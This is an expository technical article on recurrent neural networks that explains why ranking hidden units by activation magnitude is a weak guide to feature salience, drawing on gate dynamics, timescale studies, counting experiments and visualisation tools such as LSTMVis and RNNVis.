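# Reading Feature Salience from Activation Magnitudes in Recurrent Network Hidden States

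## How a recurrent network sets the values in its hidden state

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time, such as a sentence word by word or a computer program character by character. It carries a fixed-length list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step, the network uses the same learned weights to compute a new hidden state from the old one and the current input. Another set of weights, the readout, turns the hidden state into an output, such as a prediction of the next word.

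Each position in the hidden state is a unit, and its value at a given step is the unit's activation. An activation can be positive or negative, and its magnitude is its size without the sign. Published networks have anywhere from one unit to more than a thousand per layer. A feature is a property of the input or the task that the network may represent, such as whether the current character falls inside a quotation. Features and units do not necessarily match one to one, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that studying single neurons reveals little where a network spreads its information over combinations of them. But Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, found some units that did match features, turning on inside quotes or comments in the text a network was processing.

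Once a few units have labels like that, a quick way to interpret the network is to sort the units of the hidden state at one step by magnitude and treat the largest as marking the most salient features. Feature salience here means how strongly a given hidden state represents a feature. If the quotation unit is at 0.92 and a unit for indentation is at −0.11, then by this method "inside a quotation" is the salient feature and indentation is barely represented.

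Inferring a feature's salience from the size of its activation has some logic behind it. A readout usually multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products, so if two units have equal weights, the one at 0.9 moves the output nine times as far as the one at 0.1. The method also needs only the activations. People still make this inference. In *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (2026) ranked the words of a sentence by the length of their hidden vectors in BERT, a transformer language model, and treated the words with the longest vectors as the most meaningful. Their results give some reason for caution. In "Who is the prime minister of Canada?" the word "Canada" scored 21.40 and the word "of" scored 21.38. The question mark scored 10.9 there and 21.0 in a nearly identical question about France. BERT is not recurrent,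 and the study compares words rather than units, so it illustrates the inference but does not test the recurrent version.

### Which comparison, and which kind of salience

The inference depends on comparing different units at the same step. Comparing a single unit's values across the steps of a sequence, or at the same point in different inputs, is much safer. The unit's weights stay fixed in both cases, so any peculiarity of its scale affects all the values alike, and an observer can see if it always runs high. Unit 12 and unit 407 have different weights, so a difference between their values may reflect only a difference in scale.

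Much of the early evidence that seems to support reading magnitudes comes from these safer comparisons of the same dimension across phrases. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) plotted the 60 values of phrase representations as heat maps and saw that modifiers such as "a lot" and "so much" strengthened the values in a few dimensions. This suggests that size can track intensity within one dimension, but it doesn't show whether a value of 0.8 in one dimension means more than a value of 0.4 in another.

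Li and colleagues also used "salience" for a second quantity, now usually called gradient saliency. They took the derivative of a class score $S$ with respect to each coordinate of an input vector $e$, then took its absolute value. This measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in that coordinate. The same derivative can be computed for the units of a hidden state, where it may be entirely unrelated to their magnitudes. A unit at 0.9 with no path to the output has a gradient of zero, while a unit at 0.02 may have a very large one. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes both the plain derivative and a common variant that multiplies it by the value itself, which mixes sensitivity with magnitude.

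Gradients can also be an unreliable measure of salience. Li and colleagues gave a simple recurrent network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Gradient saliency was almost entirely on the second clause, yet the network classified the sentence as very negative. It classified "though the plot is interesting" on its own as positive, so it must have relied on the first clause, where the gradients were small. Li and colleagues suggested that first derivatives are too rough an approximation for a strongly non-linear function. A squashing function near its limit would produce the same pattern, because small changes to its input have almost no effect on its output, however much the value matters.

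### The update equations

A network's update rule determines how its activations get their size, and three rules cover most of the networks in the literature. In the notation of *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018), $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the hidden state. The matrices $W$ multiply the input, the matrices $U$ multiply the previous hidden state, and the vectors $b$ are learned constants called biases. The function $\tanh$ maps any number to between −1 and 1, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The symbol $\circ$ means unit-by-unit multiplication.

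The simple recurrent network, or Elman network, has a single line:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds an internal memory vector, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates. A gate is a learned factor between 0 and 1:

$$f_t = \sigma(W^f x_t + U^f h_{t-1} + b^f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W^i x_t + U^i h_{t-1} + b^i)$$
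$$o_t = \sigma(W^o x_t + U^o h_{t-1} + b^o)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W^c x_t + U^c h_{t-1} + b^c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell value is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result is passed to the hidden state. The 1997 design had no forget gate. Later work added it so that a cell could reset itself. *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) concluded from 5,400 experimental runs that the forget gate and the final $\tanh$ are the two most critical parts of an LSTM.

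The gated recurrent unit (GRU), from Cho and colleagues in 2014, manages without a separate cell state:

$$z_t = \sigma(W^z x_t + U^z h_{t-1} + b^z)$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W^r x_t + U^r h_{t-1} + b^r)$$
$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(U^h (r_t \circ h_{t-1}) + W^h x_t + b^h)$$
$$h_t = z_t \circ h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \circ \tilde{h}_t$$

In the GRU as written here, the update gate $z_t$ sets the share of the old value in the new one. Karpathy and colleagues swap $z_t$ and $1-z_t$, which has often confused people comparing gate plots. The reset gate $r_t$ affects the new value only through the candidate.

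| Network | What it carries forward | Range | What the readout receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tanh network | $h_t$ | −1 to 1 | $h_t$ |
| GRU | $h_t$ | −1 to 1 | $h_t$ |
| LSTM | $c_t$ and $h_t$ | $c_t$: no fixed limit; $h_t$: −1 to 1 | $h_t$ only |

In the simple network, the limits follow from the outermost $\tanh$. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) shows that if a linear function replaces it, the state can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. In the GRU, the limits follow from the last line. The factors $z_t$ and $1-z_t$ add up to 1, so each new value is a weighted average of the old value and a candidate between −1 and 1. If the old value is also in that range, the new value must be too. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) proves this and adds that a value that starts outside the range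 converges into it exponentially fast.

The LSTM computes its forget and input gates separately, so both can be near 1 at once. The cell then keeps nearly all of its old value and adds nearly all of the candidate. A cell that starts at zero can grow in magnitude by up to 1 per step, reaching at most 100 after a hundred steps. The final $\tanh$ keeps the hidden state between −1 and 1, so the hidden state can't grow in the same way.

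Not every LSTM variant has this property. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) used a version that caps the input gate at $1-f_t$, which keeps the cell state between −1 and 1. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) removes both $\tanh$ functions and the output gate, so the cell state and hidden state are the same vector, with no squashing function applied to it. The same paper notes that the scale of an ordinary LSTM's state depends on time, and removes this dependence by dividing each of the two remaining gates by their sum. Comparing magnitudes therefore requires knowing which variant the network uses.

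Published plots of "activations" show different vectors, so the reader also has to know which one a plot shows. Karpathy and colleagues coloured their text by $\tanh(c_t)$, Weiss and colleagues plotted $c_t$, and Li and colleagues plotted the LSTM's output, $h_t$.

### What makes a value large

A unit's activation depends partly on the current input. In a simple network, evidence of 0.5 for some property, multiplied by a weight of 1, gives an activation of $\tanh(0.5)$, or about 0.46. With a weight of 6, the same evidence gives $\tanh(3)$, or about 0.995. A unit with a bias of 2 has an activation of about 0.96 even without evidence. These weights and biases are fixed properties of each unit, and nothing in particular about training makes them uniform across units.

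An LSTM cell's value also decays when nothing new is added to it, because each step multiplies the value by the forget gate. After 20 steps, 36% of the original value remains if the gate is at 0.95, and 82% if it is at 0.99. Two cells that received equally strong evidence at the same moment can therefore end up differing by a factor of more than two because their gates differ by 0.04.

Accumulation can make a weak, persistent signal larger than a strong, brief one. If a cell has a forget gate of 0.95 and gains 0.05 at every step, its value reaches 0.64 after 20 steps. A cell with the same forget gate that took in a single value of 1.0 twenty steps ago now holds 0.36. If the weak signal continues indefinitely, the first cell's value levels off at 1.0, which is the gain per step divided by one minus the forget gate. With a forget gate of 0.99, it would level off at 5.

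How long a cell retains information and how strongly it writes new input are often linked, too. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, proposed setting the initial gate biases according to how long the data require the network to retain information, a scheme they called chrono initialization. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) explains that a forgetting time of about $T$ steps then requires a forget gate around $1-1/T$ and an input gate around $1/T$. One full-strength input would therefore move a cell with $T=5$ by about 0.2, twenty times as much as the 0.01 it would move a cell with $T=100$. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) points out that under this scheme the two gates sum to 1 when the hidden state is at zero, exactly as in a GRU, but training can then change the LSTM's gates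 so that they no longer do.

A squashing function saturates when it is so close to its limit that large changes in its input barely change its output. Cell values of 3 and 6 give $\tanh$ values of 0.995 and 0.99999, so doubling the cell value from 3 to 6 changes the hidden state by only half a percent. Near zero, $\tanh$ is almost a straight line, so cell values of 0.1 and 0.2 nearly keep their ratio. The hidden state therefore preserves differences among small cell values but flattens them among large ones, which is a problem for a method that relies on large activations.

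Finally, the output gate scales what the cell passes to the hidden state. A cell value of 3 behind an output gate of 0.05 appears in the hidden state as 0.05 × 0.995, or about 0.05, so anyone sorting the hidden state by magnitude would overlook it. If the gate opens to 0.95 at the next step, the hidden value jumps to 0.945 with no new evidence and no change in the cell value. A small hidden value may therefore mean either that the feature is absent or that the output gate is nearly shut. This particular ambiguity does not arise in the GRU because it has no such gate between its state and its readout, a difference that *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) raises when comparing the two designs.

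The two cells above hold 0.64 from a long series of weak inputs and 0.36 from one strong event. With both output gates fully open, their hidden state values are 0.57 and 0.34. With the gates at 0.3 and 0.9, the values become 0.17 and 0.31, which reverses their ranking. Magnitude depends on the strength, recency and repetition of the evidence as well as the current gating, and a single hidden state does not contain enough information to separate these effects.

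Salience can be defined as how strongly the hidden state represents a feature at a given step. By that definition, a feature that has faded or sits behind a closed gate is less salient, whatever its history. But "salient" then means something like "currently exposed", and activation magnitudes can't support the claim people usually want to make, that the network treats one feature as more important than another. How useful this definition is depends on how trained networks use their gates.

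### Gate behaviour in trained networks

In a classic 2015 study, Karpathy and colleagues trained character-level language models, which predict the next character, on *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel's source code. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9, and measured the fraction of time each gate of each cell spent in either condition on test text.

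Several forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time. Karpathy and colleagues described the corresponding cells as nearly perfect integrators, which add up their inputs and lose very little. No forget gate was consistently left-saturated, so no cell worked purely from the current input. No cell was always exposed or always blocked by its output gate, so the exposure problem described above changes from step to step for every unit, and listing the hidden cells once cannot remove it. In the second and third layers, the gates were often close to fully open or fully shut, but in the first layer they spent little time near either limit. Karpathy and colleagues wrote that they struggled to explain this difference, though it turned up in all their models. In the first layer of their three-layer GRU, the reset gates almost never opened fully and the update gates rarely held on to the old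 value, so that layer seemed to barely use its previous state.

The cut-offs are loose for judging memory, so "nearly perfect" covers a wide range of retention. Forget gates at 0.91 and 0.999 both count as right-saturated, but after 20 steps the first leaves 15% of a value and the second leaves 98%. One of the quotation cells in the study stayed on for about 230 characters. It would need a forget gate of about 0.997 to keep even half of its value that long by retention alone, though the network may have kept replenishing the value, which the gate statistics do not show.

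A finer measure turns the gate into a time. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, considered a cell that receives no input after some step $t_0$ and ignored any influence that returns through the hidden state. The forget gate then has a constant value $f_0$, which depends only on its bias, and the cell value follows

$$c_t = f_0^{\,t-t_0}\, c_{t_0}, \qquad T = -\frac{1}{\log f_0} = \frac{1}{\log(1+e^{-b_f})}$$

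so the value shrinks by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, every $T$ steps. A gate of 0.95 gives a $T$ of 19.5 steps and a gate of 0.99 gives 99.5. For a network running on real text, Mahto and colleagues replaced $f_0$ with the gate's average over many test sequences.

That average can mislead for a single unit. If a gate stays at 1 for nineteen steps and drops to 0 on the twentieth, its average is 0.95 and the formula gives a gradual decay with a timescale of 19.5 steps, although the unit actually keeps everything for nineteen steps and then loses it all at once. The measure is still informative about the whole population of units. In a model trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard English corpus, the estimated timescales had a skewed distribution with a long tail of slow units. When Mahto and colleagues trained the same model on an artificial text in which each word depended only on the one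 before it, the distribution shrank to a narrow peak. The differences between units therefore seem to come from the structure of the training text, and a network trained on natural language will have them. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) reviews literature that also finds the forget gate central to these timescales under more general assumptions.

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, used a method from neuroscience to measure timescales without looking at the gates. They picked 77 long sentences of the form "A, and B" from Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* and ran an existing word-level LSTM language model over segment B, once after the true segment A and once after each of 30 random passages from elsewhere in the novel. Because segment B was always the same, any difference in a unit's activation had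 to come from the earlier text. This difference shrinks as the model processes more of segment B. For each unit in the top layer, Chien and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the difference and defined the unit's timescale as the point where the curve had fallen by half.

Of the 635 units that could be fitted, about 70% had timescales under 3 words. Only about 13% exceeded 7 words, and a few of these slow units still showed a large difference after more than 20. Two units that earlier work had linked to grammatical number had timescales of about 3 words, and a unit linked to syntactic structure had one of about 7. Timescales in a character-level model were similarly distributed. Over 63% of its units were under 3 characters, fewer than 15% were above 10, and the slowest took 50 characters to lose half the difference. The measurements were fairly stable across texts, with a correlation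 of 0.82 between those from the novel and those from a set of Wikipedia sentences. But they depended on punctuation, and most units retained little of the earlier segment when it ended in a full stop.

Most of the numbers in one hidden state of that model reflect roughly the last two words, and a small minority reflect something further back. This makes magnitudes within a state hard to compare, because sorting all 650 numbers by magnitude mixes recent and old events in a single list, with no way to tell them apart from the numbers alone. The slow minority may also matter most for some tasks. *Slower is Better* (2021) builds an LSTM whose cells forget along a power law instead of exponentially, and reports that a small set of slowly decaying units kept the task-relevant information.

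In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) isolated single cells from a trained LSTM, fed each one a step signal (zero, then one) and timed how long its output took to settle. In a network of 64 cells that classified handwritten digits pixel by pixel, about 20 cells settled fast and about 10 slowly. They also measured how far each output moved and proposed ranking the cells' contributions by that amplitude. Because every cell receives the same test signal, this compares sizes more cleanly than reading off one hidden state. However, a cell may behave quite differently when cut off from its neighbours.

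### Counting by growing a value

A large cell value has an exact meaning when an LSTM uses the cell to count. A network has to count to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, written $a^n b^n$. Weiss and colleagues showed that an LSTM can do this in one cell. The forget and input gates stay at 1, and the candidate is +1 for every a and −1 for every b, so the cell value is the number of a's minus the number of b's. The string is balanced when the value returns to zero. The cell state has no upper limit, so the count can keep growing.

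A GRU cannot count this way without limit, because its averaging keeps its values between −1 and 1. With the update gate at 0.95 and a candidate of 1, the first *a* adds 0.05 to the unit, the twentieth adds 0.019, and the steps keep shrinking towards zero. *Counting in Language with RNNs* shows that trained GRUs take smaller and smaller steps of this kind to avoid erasing the count so far. A simple tanh network has the same problem because its outer tanh also keeps values between −1 and 1. Both networks can still count up to some limit by using small steps.

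Weiss and colleagues then trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units each on $a^n b^n$, with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM clearly used particular cells to count and was correct up to $n=256$. The GRU made errors within its training range, accepting strings with one b too many from $n=39$ onwards, and none of its units clearly counted. On random test strings, which included near misses, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%.

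The LSTM's counter still leaked. Its gates came close to 1 without reaching it, so it might add 0.99 for an a and subtract 0.98 for a b, and these errors built up over hundreds of steps. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained ten single-cell LSTMs on balanced sequences of up to 50 brackets. All ten were essentially perfect at lengths up to 100 but failed on every sequence of length 1,000, on average around position 917. GRUs failed around position 473. In a test with 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most LSTMs failed shortly before the end, which is consistent with a slow leak. If the forget gate is 0.9999 and everything else is exact, the cell holds about 488 after 500 opening brackets and returns to zero after about 476 closing ones.

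El-Naggar and colleagues found gates at their limits in only a few of their networks. This does not contradict the many saturated gates that Karpathy and colleagues reported in 2015, because they classed a gate as saturated above 0.9, while exact counting requires a gate value of 1.

Tests can also overstate how well LSTMs count. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (2023) notes that in earlier work, LSTMs that seemed to have learned balanced brackets in tests up to length 100 made errors in later tests at lengths under 1,000. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained LSTMs on strings of equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, up to length 40, and tested them on longer ones. Their average accuracy was 99% when the incorrect strings were random, but 74% when the incorrect strings were off by only a letter or so.

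Dave and colleagues trace part of the failure to the step from cell to hidden state. The count grows in the cell, but the readout receives only its $\tanh$, which saturates long before the counting is over. If each letter adds 1, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the $\tanh$ to exactly 1 from a count of 10 upwards. The network can still test whether a counter is back at zero, because $\tanh$ is steep there, but Weiss and colleagues note in a footnote that it cannot compare two counters. Counts of 20 and 200, for example, produce the same value in the hidden state.

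## Ranking the units of one state on a common scale

Researchers have been plotting the hidden units of recurrent networks since at least 1991. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes how Elman that year related the activations of a network trained on an artificial language to grammatical relations such as agreement. Later plotting tools usually put all the units of a hidden state on one scale, even though each unit has its own usual level and range, which depend on its weights, biases and gates.

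### Heat maps and sorted lists

A heat map of hidden states is a grid with one row per unit and one column per step. The colour of each cell depends only on $h_{t,i}$, the activation of unit $i$ at step $t$, and every row uses the same colour scale. Comparing different units at the same step, down a column, is riskier than following one unit over time along a row.

MathWorks' tutorial *Visualize Activations of LSTM Network* plots the first 10 of 100 LSTM units and describes the result as showing "how strongly each hidden unit activates". As printed, the code feeds the network the first time step of the recording on every pass through its loop, so the changes along each row are responses to a constant input, although they look like responses to a changing one. Karpathy and colleagues coloured their text according to one cell at a time, from red at −1 to blue at +1, which avoided comparing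 units with each other.

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) tried heat maps in an early prototype of LSTMVis, then dropped them as the main display. They objected that hue is a poor way to show a value and that the plot scales badly to large hidden states. It also draws attention to neighbouring rows, although the order of the units is arbitrary. Plots of single cells also become less useful as networks grow, and it is hard to draw definite or quantitative conclusions from them, according to *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017).

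The colour range can hide differences too. If one LSTM cell has counted up to 40 and the others hold values between −1 and 1, a colour scale wide enough to include 40 makes the other cells look alike.

Sorting by absolute value turns one column of the heat map into a list. It puts the units in the order

$$|h_{t,(1)}| \ge |h_{t,(2)}| \ge \dots \ge |h_{t,(n)}|$$

and returns the first $k$ of them. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, state the reasoning behind this outright: a unit with a larger absolute value is "more activated or stores more information". The list always contains $k$ units, even if nothing in the state is unusual, and the cut-off may fall between 0.412 and 0.411. It also hides each unit's usual level, so a unit that is always large appears at every step.

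### Thresholds in LSTMVis

LSTMVis uses a threshold instead of a fixed number of units. The user selects a span of text, from step $a$ to step $b$, and sets a threshold $\ell$. The tool then collects the units that stay at or above the threshold throughout the span:

$$S_1 = \{\,c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\,\}$$

The user can also require these units to be below the threshold on the word just before the span, the word just after it, or both.

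Next, LSTMVis searches the rest of the data for similar passages. It builds the corresponding set $S_2$ for each candidate span, using the same threshold, and ranks the candidates by the number of units shared with $S_1$, $|S_1 \cap S_2|$. It breaks ties in favor of the candidate with fewer extra units, and then by span length. For example, if $S_1$ contains units 3, 7 and 12, a span with only those units on ranks above one that also has units 20 and 31 on. The tool returns the 50 best matches, and the user looks for what they have in common.

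Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language of nested brackets, where the digits in each string gave the current nesting depth. Selecting an opening bracket at the fourth level picked out several units, and the matching passages were also at the fourth level. They then trained an LSTM with two layers of 650 units on the Penn Treebank. Selecting the noun phrase "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, and selecting a span beginning with "has invited" returned verb phrases.

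A few good matches could be a coincidence, and Strobelt and colleagues stress that the tool can't confirm a hypothesis. They therefore computed $S_1$ for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the corpus and projected the sets onto two dimensions, where the two phrase types separated. This is good evidence that the pattern of units above the threshold carries information about phrase type, but it doesn't show that the units with the highest values carry most of that information.

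When the threshold $\ell$ is 0.6, units at 0.61 and 0.99 count equally, and a unit that dips to 0.59 on one word of a long phrase drops out. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6, as Strobelt and colleagues do for the phrase "a little prince", can only shrink the set of selected units, so the number that seem to be involved depends partly on the user's choice. Using a single threshold also assumes that all units have the same range. Strobelt and colleagues found cell states easier to work with than hidden states, but an LSTM's cell state has no fixed limit, so a value of 0.6 may be a rare peak for one cell and far below average for another.

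The option to require a low value just before the span partly corrects for this. A unit that always sits near 0.88 passes a threshold of 0.6 on every word, but it can't be below 0.6 on the word before. Even without this option, such units matter less in the matching step, because they add one to the overlap for every candidate and so don't affect the ranking.

### Average responses in RNNVis

Ming and colleagues' tool, RNNVis, measures how much each word changes a unit. The method starts from the readout. If $u_k$ contains the readout weights for class $k$ and the hidden state starts at zero, the final state is the sum of all the changes along the way, so

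$$\exp(u_k^\top h_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp(u_k^\top \Delta h_t), \qquad \Delta h_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$$

The left side is the score for class $k$ before normalisation, so each word's change to the hidden state multiplies that score by an exact factor.

The same word can cause different changes in different contexts, so Ming and colleagues take the average. For a word $w$ that occurs $N_w$ times, the estimated expected response of unit $i$ is

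$$\hat{s}(w)_i = \frac{1}{N_w} \sum_{t\,:\,w_t = w} \Delta h_{t,i}$$

RNNVis explains a unit by listing the $m$ words that produce its largest absolute expected responses, where the user chooses $m$. This compares one unit's responses to different words, so the unit's scale does not affect the ranking of the words.

The expected response is less closely connected to the output than the derivation suggests, because it leaves out the readout weights. A unit with a large response may therefore have little effect on any class. For LSTMs, Ming and colleagues also use changes in the cell state instead of the hidden state, and the product formula doesn't hold for the cell state because the readout doesn't receive it directly.

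Averaging can also hide a strong response. Suppose a unit tracks quotations in a text that uses the same character to open and close them. The unit's activation rises from 0 to 0.9 at the first quotation mark and falls back to 0 at the second. Its average change at a quotation mark is therefore zero, even though no other character changes its activation.

Context causes less extreme versions of the same problem. *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states in recurrent neural networks* notes that one word can produce vastly different hidden states depending on the words before it, and that words near the start of a sequence usually have a larger impact. Ming and colleagues found an example in a sentiment classifier, where the word "though" moved one group of units much further in "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" than when the two clauses came in the opposite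 order. RNNVis displays the spread of responses around the average, so a user who checks it can catch such cases.

To group units and words together, RNNVis next treats each one as a node in a graph and weights the link between word $w$ and unit $i$ by $\hat{s}(w)_i$. A spectral co-clustering algorithm then divides both sets at once, so that strongly linked words and units end up in the same cluster. The user chooses the number of clusters. With ten clusters for an LSTM with 200 units per layer, the algorithm put prepositions such as "with", "for" and "by" in one cluster and modal verbs such as "would" and "could" in another.

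Unlike the word lists, these clusters compare responses across units, so differences in scale matter again. For display, the user in this case study also removed links weaker than 20% of the strongest one. In an LSTM, a few cells with a very large range could raise this cutoff enough to hide the links of cells with smaller ranges.

The clusters still helped find a fault. Ming and colleagues trained a GRU with 50 units to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative. An expert noticed that common negative words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the display. The training data had about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the researchers balanced the data, test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9% and the missing words appeared.

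When RNNVis displays an individual sentence, it goes back to raw magnitudes. One of its measures, called preserved information, estimates how much of a cluster $H$ survives from one step to the next:

$$\beta_t = \sum_{j \in H} |h_{t-1,j}| \, \min\!\left(1, \max\!\left(0, \frac{h_{t,j}}{h_{t-1,j}}\right)\right)$$

A unit that falls from 0.8 to 0.6 contributes 0.6, and a unit that changes sign contributes nothing. But a unit that stays at 0.88 regardless of the text contributes 0.88 at every step, even though its value carries no information about the text.

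In *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings*, Sawatzky, Bergner and Popowich (2019) doubted that activation values reveal much without an interpretation. They trained a linear classifier to predict the next word from each whole vector inside an LSTM, rather than reading individual values. From the top layer's hidden state, the classifier reached a perplexity of 70 (lower is better), close to the network's own 66.5. From the same layer's cell state, the perplexity was several orders of magnitude higher. Sawatzky and colleagues attribute this to the long-term information in the cell state and to the missing output gate. Poor fitting may also have contributed, because assigning equal probability to all 14,787 words in the vocabulary would give a perplexity of only 14,787.

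### Standardising each unit

A less drastic solution is to keep the individual units and measure each one against its own history. This requires running the network over a large reference text and recording the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of every unit. The standardised score of unit $i$ at step $t$ is then

$$z_{t,i} = \frac{h_{t,i} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The score gives the number of standard deviations between the unit's current value and its usual value. The following four units show how much this can change a ranking:

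| Unit | Activation | Mean | Standard deviation | Standardised score | Rank by magnitude | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | −0.60 | −0.10 | 0.25 | −2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 4 | 3 |

The order is 1, 2, 3, 4 when the units are ranked by magnitude, and 3, 2, 4, 1 when they are ranked by the absolute value of the standardised score. Unit 1 has by far the largest activation, at 0.90, but it is almost always that large, so you can infer very little about the current input from it. Unit 3's activation is only 0.20, but that is four standard deviations from its mean, so something in the sequence has probably moved it.

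Standardising also means that the score measures how unusual a value is rather than how large it is. Unit 1 might track a property that holds throughout the reference text, such as the text being computer code. The network may represent that property strongly and use it at every step, but the standardised score will be close to zero because the mean already includes the property's effect on the activation. A reference text with both code and prose would give the same activation a much higher score, so the choice of reference text can change the ranking.

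The score is also higher for rarer features. For example, a unit might be at 0.9 inside quotations and 0 elsewhere. If quotations make up 5% of the text, the mean is 0.045, the standard deviation is about 0.196, and the score inside a quotation is about 4.4. If quotations make up half the text, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.45, and the score is 1.0, even though the activation means the same thing. In the second text, the unit also scores −1.0 outside quotations, so a ranking by absolute score can't distinguish being inside a quotation from being outside one.

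Units whose activations barely vary cause a different problem. Unit 4 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.09 would give it a score of 5 and rank it first. Such a small change might matter if the readout gives the unit a large weight, or it might be irrelevant. Anyone using standardised scores should therefore also check the raw change and be wary of units with very small standard deviations.

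### Negative values

Sorting by magnitude treats −0.9 and 0.9 alike. Suppose a unit sits near −0.95 outside quotations and near 0.95 inside them. It will almost always be at the top of a sorted list, so labelling it "inside a quotation" gives the wrong reading whenever the text is outside one. A better label would be "quotation or not", with the sign showing which condition holds. The network represents both conditions equally strongly, and a value near zero would mean that it represents neither clearly.

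Ming and colleagues found that units in their sentiment classifier encoded opposite sentiments with positive and negative values. In the version trained on balanced data, "worst" and "excellent" produced nearly opposite responses across the hidden state. Two cells in their language model both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs.

With a positive threshold, the LSTMVis rule $h_{t,c} \ge \ell$ counts a unit at −0.9 as off, just like a unit at 0. Taking the absolute value first would count the unit at −0.9 as on, but it would confuse quotations with their absence in the example above. We can't tell from a single state whether a negative value marks an opposite feature or the absence of one. That depends on the unit's resting value when the feature is irrelevant, which we can find only by looking at many steps. Unit 2 in the table rests near −0.10, so its −0.60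 looks more like an active response than an absence.

### Which changes leave the network's behaviour the same

If someone can change the values of the units without changing any output, then the network's behaviour doesn't determine those values, and a ranking based on their magnitudes is partly arbitrary. How much the values can change in this way depends on the function that the network applies at each step.

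A purely linear recurrence has the most freedom. Take a network with

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

where $y_t$ is the output. For any invertible matrix $S$, replace the weights with

$$A' = SAS^{-1}, \qquad B' = SB, \qquad C' = CS^{-1}$$

and start from $Sh_0$. The new hidden state is $Sh_t$ at every step, and the output is $CS^{-1}Sh_t = Ch_t$, exactly as before. Suppose the original state is (0.9, 0.1). If the first new unit holds $h_1 - 9h_2$ and the second keeps $h_2$, the state becomes (0, 0.1), and the unit that was at the top is now at the bottom. In fact, an invertible matrix can turn any non-zero state into any other non-zero state of the same length.

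The ranking of the units in one state of a linear network is therefore arbitrary. Standardising the units doesn't solve the problem, because the transformation can mix them, giving each new unit a different history of activations. Only statements about combinations of units together with the weights applied to them keep their meaning.

Networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero, have less freedom. For a positive number $\alpha$, $\max(0, \alpha z) = \alpha \max(0, z)$, so multiplying everything that enters a unit by $\alpha$ multiplies its activation by $\alpha$. Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, proved that every unit of a recurrent ReLU network can have its own factor. For a single layer, the weights change as follows:

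$$W_{\text{in}}[j,k] \to \alpha_j W_{\text{in}}[j,k], \qquad W_{\text{rec}}[j,k] \to \frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_k} W_{\text{rec}}[j,k], \qquad W_{\text{out}}[j,k] \to \frac{1}{\alpha_k} W_{\text{out}}[j,k]$$

Here $W[j,k]$ is the weight from unit or input $k$ to unit or output $j$, and any bias of unit $j$ is also multiplied by $\alpha_j$. With a factor of 10, an activation of 0.3 becomes 3. The unit's weight to itself doesn't change, because it is both multiplied and divided by 10, and every other weight from the unit is divided by 10. A recurrent network reuses its weights at every step, so each unit must have the same factor throughout the sequence. Neyshabur and colleagues also proved that no other unit-by-unit rescaling is possible under this constraint.

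Rescaling can therefore reverse the order of two active units in a ReLU network without affecting the output. But zeros remain zeros, so the set of active units is meaningful even though their order isn't. Rescaling also preserves ratios between one unit's values at different steps. It preserves standardised scores too, because the factor multiplies the activation, the mean and the standard deviation, and cancels out.

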